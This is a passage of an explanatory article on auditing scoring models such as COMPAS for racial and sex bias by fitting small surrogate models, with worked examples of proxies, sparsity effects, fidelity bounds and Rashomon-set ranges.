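| Work and education | Both | 0 of 12 |
| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |

For the general score, outsiders therefore have four of the 26 items, plus the defendant's age. One of the missing items is about how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage. If Black defendants report difficulty more often, their answers could raise their scores even if race is not an input, and a student model trained without those answers would show a race effect. Rudin and colleagues make this objection to both Tan's student and ProPublica's regression.

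The missing items can distort other curves too. Tan's student gives 18- and 19-year-olds low scores, whereas Rudin and colleagues' reconstructed age term is highest for the youngest defendants. This may be because very young people have lower values on the missing items, and the student's age curve includes that effect. The student also had few examples of them to learn from, since only 3% of the people in Tan and colleagues' data were between 18 and 20.

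Northpointe objected to the reconstruction, as Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) describe in their reply, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. The company said that the formula in its guide was an informal description, and that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the link between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer. Using the wrong variable may therefore partly explain their earlier finding that COMPAS depended only weakly on criminal history. It could also make race look more important than it is, if race helped to predict the arrests that the charge counts missed.

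COMPAS scores in Broward County differed greatly by race, but neither ProPublica's race coefficient nor the difference in error rates shows that the formula treats two defendants differently when all their answers are the same. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was about as unfair as COMPAS when measured by error rates. A distilled model that fits well without race doesn't rule out racial bias in COMPAS, because the unseen answers about work and drug use could be acting as proxies for race. It is unknown whether those answers raise Black defendants' scores by more than their real risk justifies.

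According to Northpointe, every agency that uses COMPAS already has all the risk variables and the scoring rules. A county could therefore answer much of what outsiders could not by refitting the student model with all 26 items and checking whether the race curve goes flat. If it did, the county would still need to find out which answers produced the difference between groups, and whether those answers predict reoffending equally well for both. It would also have to study how judges use the scores. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* points out that the algorithm informs the decision but doesn't make it, so even a public formula would leave part of the process unexplained.

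## Does sparsity hide dependence on a protected attribute, or create it?

Sparsity can do both. A small student may leave out an attribute the network uses, because a proxy that stays in the student accounts for most of the attribute's effect. It may also include an attribute the network ignores, because the attribute stands in for inputs the student lacks. The argument over COMPAS raised both possibilities, and outsiders couldn't settle it without the formula. Made-up networks with known formulas make it easier to see when each one happens.

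### How a proxy hides direct use

Suppose a network scores applicants with the formula

$$f = Z + 0.3A,$$

where *Z* is a score for the applicant's postcode and *A* is group, coded −1 and 1 in two groups of equal size. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Changing an applicant's group and nothing else moves the score by 0.6, which is about half a standard deviation of the network's scores.

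An auditor fits a linear student with an L1 penalty by minimising

$$\tfrac12 E\big[(f-b_Z Z-b_A A)^2\big]+\lambda\big(|b_Z|+|b_A|\big).$$

As long as both coefficients are positive, the best values satisfy

$$b_Z+0.8\,b_A=1.24-\lambda,\qquad 0.8\,b_Z+b_A=1.1-\lambda.$$

The 1.24 is the covariance of the network's score with postcode (1 + 0.3 × 0.8), and the 1.1 is its covariance with group (0.8 + 0.3). The solution is

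$$b_Z=1-\frac{\lambda}{1.8},\qquad b_A=0.3-\frac{\lambda}{1.8}.$$

The coefficient on group reaches zero when λ is 0.54 and stays there for any larger penalty. If the auditor then refits the student with postcode alone and no penalty, postcode gets a coefficient of 1.24. The extra 0.24 is the part of group's effect that postcode captures. The network's scores have variance 1.57, so the student explains 1.24²/1.57, or about 98%, of that variance. Because the student closely matches the network using only postcode, the auditor could easily conclude that the network doesn't use group directly.

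The student reproduces most of the gap between the groups' average scores, which is 2.2 points in the network and 1.98 in the student. But the student's gap comes entirely from postcode, while 0.6 of the network's 2.2 points come directly from group. Legally, that difference could turn a case of disparate treatment into one of disparate impact.

A stronger proxy makes group harder to remove, because the penalty has to reach 0.3(1 + ρ) before group drops out, where ρ is the correlation between postcode and group. But removing group then reduces fidelity less. After refitting, the student without group leaves a variance of 0.09(1 − ρ²) unexplained, which is 8.3% of the total when ρ is 0, 2.1% when it is 0.8, and 0.5% when it is 0.95. An auditor who picks the smallest student beyond which fidelity barely improves is therefore most likely to leave out group when a close proxy is available.

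With real data, chance also affects which inputs the student keeps. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) notes that when inputs are highly correlated, an L1 penalty tends to keep one of them fairly arbitrarily, and that small changes in the data can change which one. Two auditors studying the same network with different samples of applicants could therefore get different students, one containing race and the other postcode.

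### Sparse and dense models of the same data

Chang and colleagues compared sparse and dense GAMs on real records. They built both kinds from boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects errors left by earlier trees. The dense model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), takes the inputs in turn, so every input can explain some of the remaining error. The sparse model always grows the next tree on the input that reduces the error most. It picks a strong proxy for race early and often, which leaves little error for race itself to explain.

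Chang and colleagues trained a dense model and a sparse one to predict reoffending among 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data, and incomes above $50,000 among 32,561 people in the Adult dataset of US census records. The two models were nearly equally accurate. On COMPAS, the dense model had a 74.3% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 74.5% for the sparse model. On Adult, the figures were 93.0% and 92.8%. In both datasets, the dense model's curves for race and sex showed clear effects, while the sparse model's were flat or nearly flat. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which model is causally right, but they recommend the dense one for finding possible bias, because people can then investigate any effects it shows.

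How an algorithm divides up an effect that several inputs share also matters, not just how many inputs the model uses. By Chang and colleagues' own measure, a third algorithm, which penalises jumps in the curves, was about as sparse as the sparse EBM on the COMPAS data, yet it showed an effect of race.

Chang and colleagues then measured each model's cross-entropy loss for each racial group. This error measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. They also retrained the dense model without race.

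| Group in the Adult data | People | Dense model's loss | Sparse model's loss | Increase in the sparse model | Increase in the dense model without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 0.309 | 0.326 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | 7.1% | 5.6% |
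| Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | 19.1% | 1.0% |

The sparse model's loss was 19% higher than the dense model's for people recorded as "Other", compared with 5% higher overall. Removing race from the dense model raised this group's loss by only 1%, so most of the increase must come from other inputs that the sparse model neglected, rather than from its flat race curve. For American Indians, by contrast, losing race could account for much of the difference. The 19% increase is also relative to a small loss, since even the sparse model had a lower loss for "Other" than for any other racial group. In the COMPAS data, the sparse model's loss was 6.5% higher for Asian defendants and 2.3% lower for Native Americans, but these groups, with 31 and 11 people, are too small to support firm conclusions.

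All these models learned from real outcomes rather than a network's scores, so the comparison doesn't directly test distillation. But an auditor who used the same algorithms to imitate a network would face the same problem, because the inputs would be just as correlated.

### How group appears when the network ignores it

Now suppose the network uses only postcode, so *f* = *Z*. If the student has both inputs, group's coefficient is zero at every strength of the L1 penalty. But if the auditor's file lacks postcode, group is the only input that can explain the scores, and its coefficient is its covariance with postcode, 0.8. The table compares the students of both networks, fitted without a penalty.

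| Network | Student's inputs | Coefficient on *Z* | Coefficient on *A* | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Z* + 0.3*A* | Postcode and group | 1 | 0.3 | 100% |
| *Z* + 0.3*A* | Postcode | 1.24 | none | 97.9% |
| *Z* + 0.3*A* | Group | none | 1.1 | 77.1% |
| *Z* | Postcode and group | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| *Z* | Postcode | 1 | none | 100% |
| *Z* | Group | none | 0.8 | 64% |

An auditor with only the group column would find a large coefficient in both cases and couldn't tell the networks apart. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns more generally that, because variables are correlated, a model that explains another model often depends on different variables from the original.

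The 0.8 correctly measures statistical dependence, since the groups' average scores differ by 1.6 points, but it is wrong as a measure of direct dependence.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) describe the same dilemma for human decisions in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. If loan officers consider payment history, and payment history is related to race but missing from the data, a regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. Controlling for too many variables can hide discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US employment case, a company required a high school diploma for promotion, although diplomas had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shown a smaller effect of race, but it would have treated the requirement as a legitimate control, and the Supreme Court found that requirement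 unlawful.

Their solution is to control for risk instead of for each input. They estimate everyone's risk from all the available information, including race, and compare decisions about people with the same estimated risk. They then calculate how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. They applied this method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one, and the differences were substantially larger than in a regression that controlled for every input. An auditor could use the method on a network's decisions, but only with data on real outcomes.

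A student can also include group by mistake when no input is missing. This can happen if the auditor replaces the L1 penalty with a squared penalty, which discourages large coefficients but rarely sets any to zero. *lassopack* (2019), a guide to statistical software, notes that a squared penalty tends to give correlated inputs similar coefficients. For the network that uses only postcode, a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared coefficients gives 0.81 on postcode and 0.14 on group. Group gets a coefficient despite having no effect of its own, because splitting postcode's effect between the two inputs reduces the sum of the squares. *Independently Interpretable Lasso* (2017) similarly criticizes methods that keep correlated inputs together for making it hard to tell which ones are really active.

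Sparsity itself can cause the same error if the network spreads its decision over more inputs than the student can use. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) give an example in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. A network approves anyone with a yes on at least two of three yes-or-no inputs, and it does not use group membership. Half the applicants belong to an advantaged group, whose members have a 90% chance of a yes on each input. The other half belong to a disadvantaged group, whose members have a 10% chance.

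Suppose the auditor allows the student only one input. A student that approves people with a yes on the first input agrees with the network 91.0% of the time, and the other two inputs do no better. A student that approves the advantaged group and refuses everyone else agrees 97.2% of the time. The most faithful one-input student therefore relies entirely on group. The best two-input student still uses group, which drops out only when the auditor allows three inputs, enough to reproduce the network exactly. Even with weaker proxies, group would beat any single input as long as each input matched group for more than about 71% of applicants.

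### Why simplification rewards the use of group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a more general result about simplifying a scoring function that ignores group. The simplified function sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Decision trees do this, as do models that drop some of their inputs. They show that if the cells ignore group and at least one contains people with different true scores, then splitting the cells by group makes the ranking more accurate and reduces the share of disadvantaged applicants among those selected.

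The theorem needs the disadvantaged group to be worse off in a specific sense. If μ is the share of the population with a given set of inputs, then for any two sets of inputs *x* and *x*′,

$$f(x)>f(x')\ \Longrightarrow\ \frac{\mu(x,\text{advantaged})}{\mu(x,\text{disadvantaged})}>\frac{\mu(x',\text{advantaged})}{\mu(x',\text{disadvantaged})}.$$

The higher the score, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the other. The proof also assumes that both groups include people with every combination of inputs and that no two sets of applicants have the same average by coincidence.

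Here is a small case with 100 applicants in each group.

| Applicant | Network's score | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, savings | 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| High income, no savings | 0.7 | 30 | 20 |
| Low income, savings | 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| Low income, no savings | 0.3 | 10 | 40 |

A student that uses only income gives a score of 0.80 to everyone with a high income and 0.40 to everyone else. If the auditor adds group as an input, high-income applicants score 0.81 in the advantaged group and 0.77 in the disadvantaged group, while low-income applicants score 0.43 and 0.39. At the same income, the student now scores disadvantaged applicants 0.04 lower, although the network gives the same score to any two people with the same income and savings. The difference arises because the student leaves out savings and uses group as a proxy for them.

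If a lender used these students to approve 70 people, the income-only version would pick at random from the 100 people with high incomes. On average, 21 of those approved would be disadvantaged, and the average network score would be 0.80. With group added, the lender would approve only the 70 advantaged people with high incomes, and the average score would rise to 0.81. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess who had a record.

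A companion theorem shows that any simple model of this kind can be changed to select people with a higher average score and include more disadvantaged people. In the example, the lender could first approve the 10 disadvantaged people with both a high income and savings, then fill the other 60 places at random from the remaining high earners. The student could not distinguish these 10 applicants from other high earners because it ignored savings. With the change, the average score rises slightly, to 0.805, and about 23 of the 70 people approved are disadvantaged.

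For an audit, the main theorem means that an effect of group in a small tree is weak evidence that the network uses group. The effect would appear even if the network ignored it. But the theorem has limits too:

- It assumes that the network ignores group, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.
- It gives the direction of the false effect but not its size. In the example, adding group lowers the student's mean squared error only from 0.0100 to 0.0095, so a modest penalty would keep group out.
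- A lower average score isn't enough to count as disadvantage. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the disadvantaged group averages 0.174 and the other group 0.182, but the disadvantaged group has the higher average at each value of the first input. A student that uses only this input and group would then seem to favour the disadvantaged group.
- It covers models that put people into cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether it extends to linear students.

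An auditor can test whether simplification created the effect of group by adding inputs to the student. In the example, adding savings removes the effect completely. If the network used group, the effect would remain however many inputs the auditor added. An effect that keeps shrinking as the student gains inputs is therefore probably a product of simplification, provided that the file contains the inputs the network uses.

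### Proxies in individual decisions

Short explanations of single decisions can also hide a protected attribute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives a formal account of this. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other characteristics. To find one, a program goes through the facts in turn and drops each one if the remaining facts still guarantee the decision. A different order can give a different explanation.

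An explanation of this kind is stronger evidence than a sparse student, which can leave out gender even when the network's decision depends on it. If the explanation leaves out gender, changing that person's gender can't change the decision, because the facts in the explanation are enough to determine it.

An explanation that doesn't mention sex may still apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien trained a one-layer neural network on a simplified version of the German Credit dataset, in which every input is yes or no. The network predicted that an applicant they call Yahya was a good credit risk. The explanation consisted of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his being single and his borrowing to buy a car. The dataset contained no single women borrowing to buy a car, so everyone in it who fitted the explanation was a man.

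To capture this, Sonna and Grastien add background knowledge *K*, a set of rules that all real people satisfy. An input *q* is a proxy for a protected attribute *p* if there is some context Φ, which mentions neither of them, such that

$$K,\Phi\not\models(p=v_p)\quad\text{but}\quad K,\Phi,(q=v_q)\models(p=v_p).$$

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and at least one real person must fit the description. In Yahya's case, knowing that someone wants a car loan doesn't reveal their gender, but knowing that they are also single does. An explanation is a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected attribute but everyone it covers has the same value of that attribute. A decision is biased if every explanation for it either contains the protected attribute or is such a factor.

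They also prove that when such a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision about every real person though only one uses the attribute directly. The proof starts with a model that ignores gender and reverses its decision for one kind of person who doesn't exist, such as a single woman with a car loan. The new model depends on gender by the direct test, because changing Yahya's gender on paper would change his result, but it makes the same decision as the original about every real applicant. The same thing happens in the postcode example at a correlation of 1, when *Z* + 0.3*A* and 1.3*Z* give every real applicant the same score.

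The definition is too strict for most audits because it requires the proxy to determine the attribute with certainty. A postcode score with a correlation of 0.8 may never do that, so it might not count as a proxy. The background knowledge is also limited by its source, since a combination missing from a dataset may still exist among future applicants.

Sonna and Grastien treat fairness separately from bias. They pair Yahya's explanation with one for women that has the same age, savings and loan length but requires the applicant not to be single. Both explanations lead to the same decision, so they call Yahya's decision fair even though it is biased by their definition. But someone has to decide that the two explanations are equivalent, and that choice largely determines whether the decision counts as fair. Their examples are a proof of concept, and they leave tests on larger datasets to future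 work.

### Four possible remedies

The simplest way to stop a penalty from removing group is to leave group unpenalised. In the formula that *lassopack* uses, every input has its own penalty weight, so the auditor can set the weight for group to zero. For the network *Z* + 0.3*A*, group then stays in the student at any penalty. But the student can now depend on group when the network does not. With a penalty of 0.1 on postcode alone, the student of the network that uses only postcode has coefficients of 0.72 on postcode and 0.22 on group, because the unpenalised group term replaces part of the effect that the penalty removes from postcode.

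Refitting both inputs without a penalty restores the correct values of 1 and 0. It can't help if postcode has already dropped out, which happens at a penalty of 0.36. Group's coefficient after refitting is then 0.8 for one network and 1.1 for the other. An auditor who leaves group unpenalised should therefore also leave its strongest proxies unpenalised.

Another option is to fit the student with and without group. When postcode is in the student, adding group raises the variance explained from 97.9% to 100% for the network that uses group, and changes nothing for the network that doesn't. A difference of 0.6 points between otherwise identical applicants adds only about 2 percentage points to the variance explained. The coefficients are a better guide, since the one on postcode falls from 1.24 to 1 when group is added. The auditor should also compare errors within groups, because the overall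 loss can hide an increase for one of them. When Chang and colleagues removed race from their dense model of the Adult data, the loss rose by 5.6% for American Indians but by less than 0.2% overall.

A dense additive student avoids dropping group. Chang and colleagues tested how well different GAMs recover known curves by generating new labels for six real datasets from five kinds of model. They scored each algorithm from 0 to 100 by its worst result across the five kinds. The dense EBM averaged 38 and its sparse version 23. But the algorithm that penalises jumps, which tends to be sparser than the dense EBM, did best with 54, so density doesn't guarantee a correct curve. Auditors who want a dense EBM should also check their software settings. According to the documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, training has been partly greedy by default since February 2024, which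 can change the curves. Setting greedy_ratio to 0 makes training similar to the older method of taking the inputs in turn.

Dense students are prone to concurvity, which *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines as the case where some curve of one input can be approximated by adding up curves of the others. If income and postcode together nearly determine group, the student can add an effect to the group curve and subtract it through the other two with almost no change in its predictions, so the group curve is close to arbitrary. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) reduce concurvity by penalising correlations between the contributions of different inputs, and report little loss of accuracy. The penalty is reasonable for someone who wants a tidy model, but in an audit it could again hide dependence on group, because one way to remove the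 correlation between the contributions of group and postcode is to flatten the group curve.

Any single student may mislead, so an auditor can report the range of results across many, for example by refitting the student on repeated samples of the audit data and counting how often group appears. *Random lasso* (2011) builds on the idea that an L1 penalty would select different members of a correlated set in different samples, so that combining the selections recovers most of the set. Refitting helps when the student is about equally likely to select race or postcode, but not with the network *Z* + 0.3*A* at a penalty well above 0.54, where almost every large sample leads to the same omission.

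The other way is to search the whole Rashomon set. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) calculate the smallest and largest demographic parity difference of any model in the set, without listing the models. They use scoring systems, which are linear models with whole-number coefficients, and limit how many coefficients can be nonzero. At a tolerance of 10%, the set includes models whose error is up to a tenth of the way from the best model's error to the error of always guessing the more common outcome.

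Langlade and colleagues' results on credit card defaults in Taiwan show that sparsity narrows the range of possible disparities between women and men. At a tolerance of 10% and with up to 15 coefficients, a model's rate of predicted default can be anywhere from 21.5 percentage points higher for women to 12 points higher for men. With at most nine coefficients, the rate is always higher for women, by between 0.9 and 12.4 points. They conclude that a scoring system this sparse and accurate can't avoid disadvantaging women. However, the 0.9 is an average over five training samples of 500 people, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so in some samples the range probably included models with a higher rate for men. The conclusion also depends on the type of model. Decision diagrams, which are like decision trees whose branches can merge, could favour either sex at the same tolerance with only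 four questions, though each question combined several inputs.

On the Adult data, at a tolerance of 20%, every scoring system with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted high incomes more often for men. On COMPAS, scoring systems with five coefficients predicted reoffending at least 18.7 points more often for African Americans. Langlade and colleagues fitted all these models to real outcomes, not to a network's decisions.

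A narrow range from very sparse students can be falsely reassuring. For the network *Z* + 0.3*A*, the only one-input student that explains at least 97% of the variance uses postcode, so the range for group's coefficient contains only zero. If the auditor allows two inputs at the same fidelity, the range runs from −0.06 to 0.66. Requiring 99% narrows it to between 0.09 and 0.51, which includes the true value of 0.3 and rules out zero. To detect direct use of group behind a proxy this strong, the auditor needs both inputs in the student and a fidelity of about 98% or more. Few readable students of real networks have reached that fidelity.

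## How is a finding from the small model checked against the full network?

When a student shows a gap between groups, an auditor needs to check whether the network's gap is about the same size and whether it comes from the inputs that the student uses. High fidelity is weaker evidence of the first than it seems, and hardly any evidence of the second. If the auditor can run the network on cases they choose, they can test both directly.

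### What fidelity guarantees

Let *f* be the network's decision and *g* the student's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let Δ be the demographic parity difference. Subtracting one model's difference from the other's gives

$$\Delta(g)-\Delta(f)=E[g-f\mid A=1]-E[g-f\mid A=0].$$

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove this identity. Each average on the right is the student's net error in one group. Someone whom only the student approves counts as +1, someone whom only the network approves counts as −1, and everyone else counts as 0. A group's net error can't exceed the share of its members on whom the two models disagree. If *d*₁ and *d*₀ are the disagreement rates in the two groups, then

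$$|\Delta(g)-\Delta(f)|\le d_1+d_0.$$

A single fidelity figure for all applicants doesn't give either rate. Suppose fidelity is 95% and 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority. The models disagree about 50 people, and all 50 may be in the minority, which would make *d*₁ 50%. If the student approves 60% of each group, the network might approve 60% of the majority and only 10% of the minority. The network would then have a 50-point gap in approval rates that doesn't appear in the student.

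The largest possible error in the student's gap is the overall disagreement rate divided by the smaller group's share of applicants. Fidelity would have to be at least 99.8% to guarantee that the student's gap is within 2 points of the network's when the minority is 10% of applicants. The guarantee is weaker for equal opportunity, which compares only people who would repay. If minority applicants who would repay are 5% of all applicants, a student with 95% fidelity could disagree with the network about every one of them.

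Errors can also cancel. Suppose that, among 100 minority applicants, the student approves 25 whom the network refuses and refuses 25 whom the network approves. It disagrees with the network about half the group, but these errors don't change the approval gap. An auditor should therefore report each group's net error as well as its disagreement rate.

Even an exact match doesn't show where the gap comes from. An unpenalised linear student that includes group as an input always has a net error of zero in both groups on the cases used to fit it, so it matches the network's gap in average scores on those cases whatever inputs the network used. The student described earlier, whose only input was group, reproduced the full 1.6-point gap of a network that used only postcode.

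### How fidelity differs between groups in practice

Balagopalan and colleagues trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on four datasets, without giving any model the protected attribute. They then fitted four kinds of explanation to each model. Two of these, GAMs and sparse decision trees, were students like those described so far. The other two explain one prediction at a time. LIME fits a sparse linear model to random variations of one case, and SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The table gives differences between groups for the neural networks, in percentage points. For the five racial groups, it averages the differences over all pairs.

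| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME: fidelity | GAM: fidelity | Tree: fidelity | GAM: net error | Tree: net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

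On the bar exam data, the GAM's fidelity for the racial group where it was lowest was 13.5 points below its overall fidelity, and the tree's was 11.5 points below. The group with the lowest fidelity was usually but not always a minority.

By the identity above, the last two columns show how far each student's gap is from the network's. This error matters more when the network's gap is small. For income, the network's gap between men and women was about 16 points, so an error of 0.3 or 0.5 points hardly matters. For deaths in intensive care, the network's gap was 2.0 points and the tree's error was 1.9. Depending on the direction of the error, the tree could show almost no gap or nearly twice the network's.

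Balagopalan and colleagues found that limiting the number of inputs worsened fidelity gaps between groups in explanations of single predictions. SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, but gaps appeared when it used fewer, and LIME's gaps widened. Trees sometimes showed the same pattern. Oversampling the smaller groups when fitting the trees didn't reliably help, and in one case it substantially increased the gap. Removing inputs that carried information about sex helped more. In the intensive care data, when the models used only ten inputs that revealed almost nothing about sex, the fidelity of GAMs and trees differed by at most 0.6 points between the sexes. An auditor looking for proxies can't use this remedy, because it removes the proxies.

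Someone with an interest in the result can also produce a student that looks faithful but fairer than its teacher, which researchers call fairwashing.

### What a regulator learns from a simple explanation

A student with low fidelity can still reproduce the network's gap between groups. Suppose a network's score is 3*X*₁ + *X*₂, where the inputs are independent and standardised. *X*₁ is unrelated to group, but *X*₂ averages 0.5 higher in one group than in the other. A student that uses only *X*₁ explains 90% of the variance in the scores but shows no gap, while one that uses only *X*₂ explains 10% and reproduces the network's gap of 0.5.

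Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, build a theory of regulation on this point. In their model, a lender wants the most accurate score, and a regulator also wants a small gap between groups. The regulator can't take in the whole scoring function and sees only a linear regression of the score on a few variables *x*_S. If the regulator demands certain coefficients β in that regression, the lender's best response is

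$$\hat f(x)=x_S^{\top}\beta+r(x),$$

where *r* is the part of the lender's preferred score that the regression misses. The regulator controls the first term and has no influence over the second. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a company that checks how a hiring algorithm treats college degrees. The algorithm can still penalise gaps in a CV as heavily as it likes, and if those gaps are related to gender, so are the scores.

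The choice of variables therefore matters a great deal. Most explanation tools pick the ones that account for the most variation in the score. Blattner and colleagues prove that a regulator worried about a group gap should instead pick the ones that best predict group membership:

$$S^*=\arg\min_{S}\ \min_{\beta}\ E\big[(A-x_S^{\top}\beta)^2\big].$$

If a weighted sum of those variables captures all the information about group in the inputs, the missed part *r* is unrelated to group, and the regression shows the whole gap in average scores.

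The test used about 300,000 US credit files and boosted trees with 518 variables to predict who would repay a credit card. Without regulation, the simulated lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Constraining the usual kind of explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and constraining the targeted kind reduced it almost to zero. Requiring the lender to use a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

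This gives an auditor a reason to fit two students, one with the inputs that best reproduce the score and one with the inputs that best predict the protected attribute. The second may have low fidelity by the usual measure. It can still only trace the gap to a group of correlated inputs, so the auditor needs other tests to find out which of them the network uses.

### How much the gap varies among good models

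Another way to judge a gap is to ask whether an equally accurate model could avoid it. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, calculate the smallest and largest gap among all models in a class that predict about as well as an existing one:

$$\min_{h\in F}\ \text{or}\ \max_{h\in F}\ \text{gap}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}(h)\le(1+\delta)\,\text{loss}(\text{existing model}).$$

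This range is also taken over the Rashomon set, but it describes the gap between groups, whereas model class reliance describes how much the models rely on an input. The method needs only the existing model's average loss, so an auditor can use it without seeing individual predictions.

Coston and colleagues applied it to COMPAS. They used logistic regressions that took age and number of prior offences as inputs and had a loss on the training data within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows how much higher the average prediction was for Black defendants than for white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

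| Defendants compared | Smallest gap in the set | Largest gap in the set | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any model in the set on all three comparisons. Coston and colleagues conclude that a "business necessity" defence of COMPAS, in which a company justifies a disparity by showing that it needs the practice, would fail. They also note that no model in the set eliminated the gap among people with the same outcome. The data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, so the ranges may be different for the full population that COMPAS scores.

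The COMPAS result also shows how an auditor could misuse such a range. The models in the set predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does, but their gaps range from −0.060 to 0.120, while the gap for COMPAS is 0.194. A range from equally accurate models therefore may not contain the gap of the model being audited. To get a range that is informative about a particular network, the auditor has to replace the loss on real outcomes with disagreement with the network, and limit that disagreement separately in each group. The network's gap then differs from any student's gap by at most the sum of the two limits.

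### Measuring the gap on the network

The simplest check is to run the network on a random sample from each group and compare approval rates. If the network approves shares *p*₁ and *p*₀ of samples of *n*₁ and *n*₀ people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$p_1-p_0\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}.$$

Suppose the network approves 50% of one group and 60% of the other. With 500 people sampled from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 3.9 to 16.1 points. If only 100 of the 1,000 people come from the first group, it runs from −0.3 to 20.3 points, and the auditor can't rule out a gap of zero. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 4,700 people from each group.

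A good student can reduce the number of queries. Running the student costs almost nothing, so the auditor can calculate its gap on a very large sample and use the network only to estimate the student's net error in each group, *m*₁ and *m*₀:

$$\Delta(f)=\Delta(g)-(m_1-m_0).$$

Because the two models usually agree, the difference between their decisions varies much less than the network's decisions do. If fidelity is 95% in both groups, about 960 queries per group give the same precision of 2 points. As with any measure of fidelity, the queries have to be new cases.

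The sample also has to include people whom the lender refused. Coston and colleagues studied 7,414 applications for personal loans from an Australian bank, which funded 44.9% of them. The bank learned whether applicants repaid only if it had funded their loans. They simulated outcomes for all applicants and compared predicted risk in disadvantaged regions with predicted risk elsewhere. For every model they tested, the gap appeared smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants. They recommend estimating default risk from the funded loans and extending the estimates to everyone else. This works only if funded and refused applicants with the same recorded information would default at the same rate.

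### Changing the attribute

If the network receives the protected attribute as an input, the auditor can check the small model's coefficient on it by changing the attribute for each person and rerunning the network. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the auditor should also report how many decisions change in each direction.

An auditor with the network's weights can calculate how steeply the output changes with the attribute, without making any swaps. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, use this slope to flag individual predictions. They take the steepest slope among slightly altered copies of each person's data so that one unusual point doesn't mislead them. In preliminary tests on the Adult and COMPAS data, the average slope was higher when an ordinary network and one trained to be fairer disagreed on a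 prediction than when they agreed. On COMPAS, though, the slopes for the two kinds of prediction had similar distributions.

A slope can badly understate the effect of a yes-or-no attribute. For example, if a network's output is 1/(1 + e^(−20(*a* − 0.5))), changing *a* from 0 to 1 raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1, but the slope at both values is below 0.001 because nearly all the change happens in between. For such attributes, swapping the value is simpler and more reliable. Neither test detects proxies, as Ngong and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

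### Unrealistic people

Changing one input can create an applicant of a kind that rarely occurs. Take the earlier example, where group and postcode score have a correlation of 0.8, and suppose postcode scores follow a bell curve within each group. The group averages are then 0.8 and −0.8, and the standard deviation in each group is 0.6. If the auditor changes only the group of an average member of the first group, the new applicant's postcode score is 2.7 standard deviations above the second group's average. Only about 1 in 260 real members of the second group score that high.

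Changing only a person's protected attribute can produce a combination of inputs that was rare in the training data, so the network's output may reflect how it happened to extrapolate from other cases. The problem gets worse with many correlated inputs, since a change of sex may contradict a first name, a medical history and a job record at once. The auditor could then find direct dependence that affects almost no real decisions, or miss dependence that affects real ones.

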